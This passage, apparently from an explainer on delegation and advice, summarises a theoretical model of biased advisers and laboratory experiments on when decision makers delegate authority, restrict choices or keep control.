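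In their theoretical model, a better-aligned system can leave such users worse off. In the uniform example, suppose a decision maker always thinks the bias is half its true size and is choosing between full delegation and deciding alone. When the true bias b is 0.6, she expects a loss of 0.09 from delegating, so she decides alone and loses 0.0833. If the developer reduces b to 0.5, she expects a loss of only 0.0625 and delegates, but her actual loss is 0.25.

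### Advice and delegation in the laboratory

In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) let decision makers choose between full delegation and advice in two games. In the first game, delegation was worse for both parties than advice, whether or not the advice was informative. Decision makers almost always kept their authority, and advisers told the truth. In the second game, theory predicted that advice would convey nothing and that both parties would do better under delegation. Decision makers chose delegation significantly more often than advice, but a substantial minority kept their authority, and some advisers still gave useful information.

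Lai and Lim explain this with a model in which people reason only a few steps ahead. The decision makers who kept their authority expected their advisers to be less strategic than the theory assumes, and the advisers' behaviour partly confirmed this. This kind of reluctance to delegate therefore reflects expectations about advisers as well as any taste for control.

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports an experiment in which 466 participants played a game where the decision maker could also restrict the adviser's choices. The game had three projects, A, B and C, and four possible states. In three states, the two parties agreed on the best project. In the fourth, the decision maker preferred A and the adviser preferred C, with B as a compromise. The experimenters varied the probability of this fourth state across groups of participants.

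When the chance of conflict was 40 per cent, full delegation gave the decision maker 60 points on average if the adviser acted selfishly. Allowing only A and B gave 70. Advice also gave 70 in the simplest informative equilibrium, but about 75 in another equilibrium where both parties sometimes choose at random. In that equilibrium, an adviser who reports the third state risks getting A instead of C, which deters some false reports. Delegation can't create this risk because an adviser with authority would never choose at random. Advice can therefore beat even the best restricted delegation when the conflict arises only in some states, which it can't do in the uniform example with a constant bias.

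The table shows how many projects decision makers allowed when they had to delegate, and what the theory recommended.

| Chance of conflict | Allowed all three | Allowed two | Allowed one | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66% | 29% | 5% | Three |
| 40% | 14% | 64% | 23% | Two |
| 60% | 13% | 45% | 42% | One |

Decision makers imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. But when the chance of conflict was 60 per cent, more than half still allowed too much. At that level of risk, allowing two projects was worth 73 points on average, compared with 83 for allowing only A.

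When decision makers could choose between advice and delegation, they often kept their authority, and their choice did not vary consistently with the chance of conflict. Advisers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed and misled the decision maker mainly when interests conflicted. Their messages were more informative than the simpler equilibria predict. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of trusting decision makers could explain the extra information, because their trust gives strategic advisers a reason to keep messages meaningful when interests agree.

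More informative messages do not always lead to better decisions. In a survey of experiments, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) describe one by Cai and Wang in which the advisers' bias should have made advice worthless. Advisers were more truthful than predicted and decision makers more trusting, yet average payoffs were close to those in the equilibrium with no information. Honest advisers and trusting decision makers were not always paired with each other.
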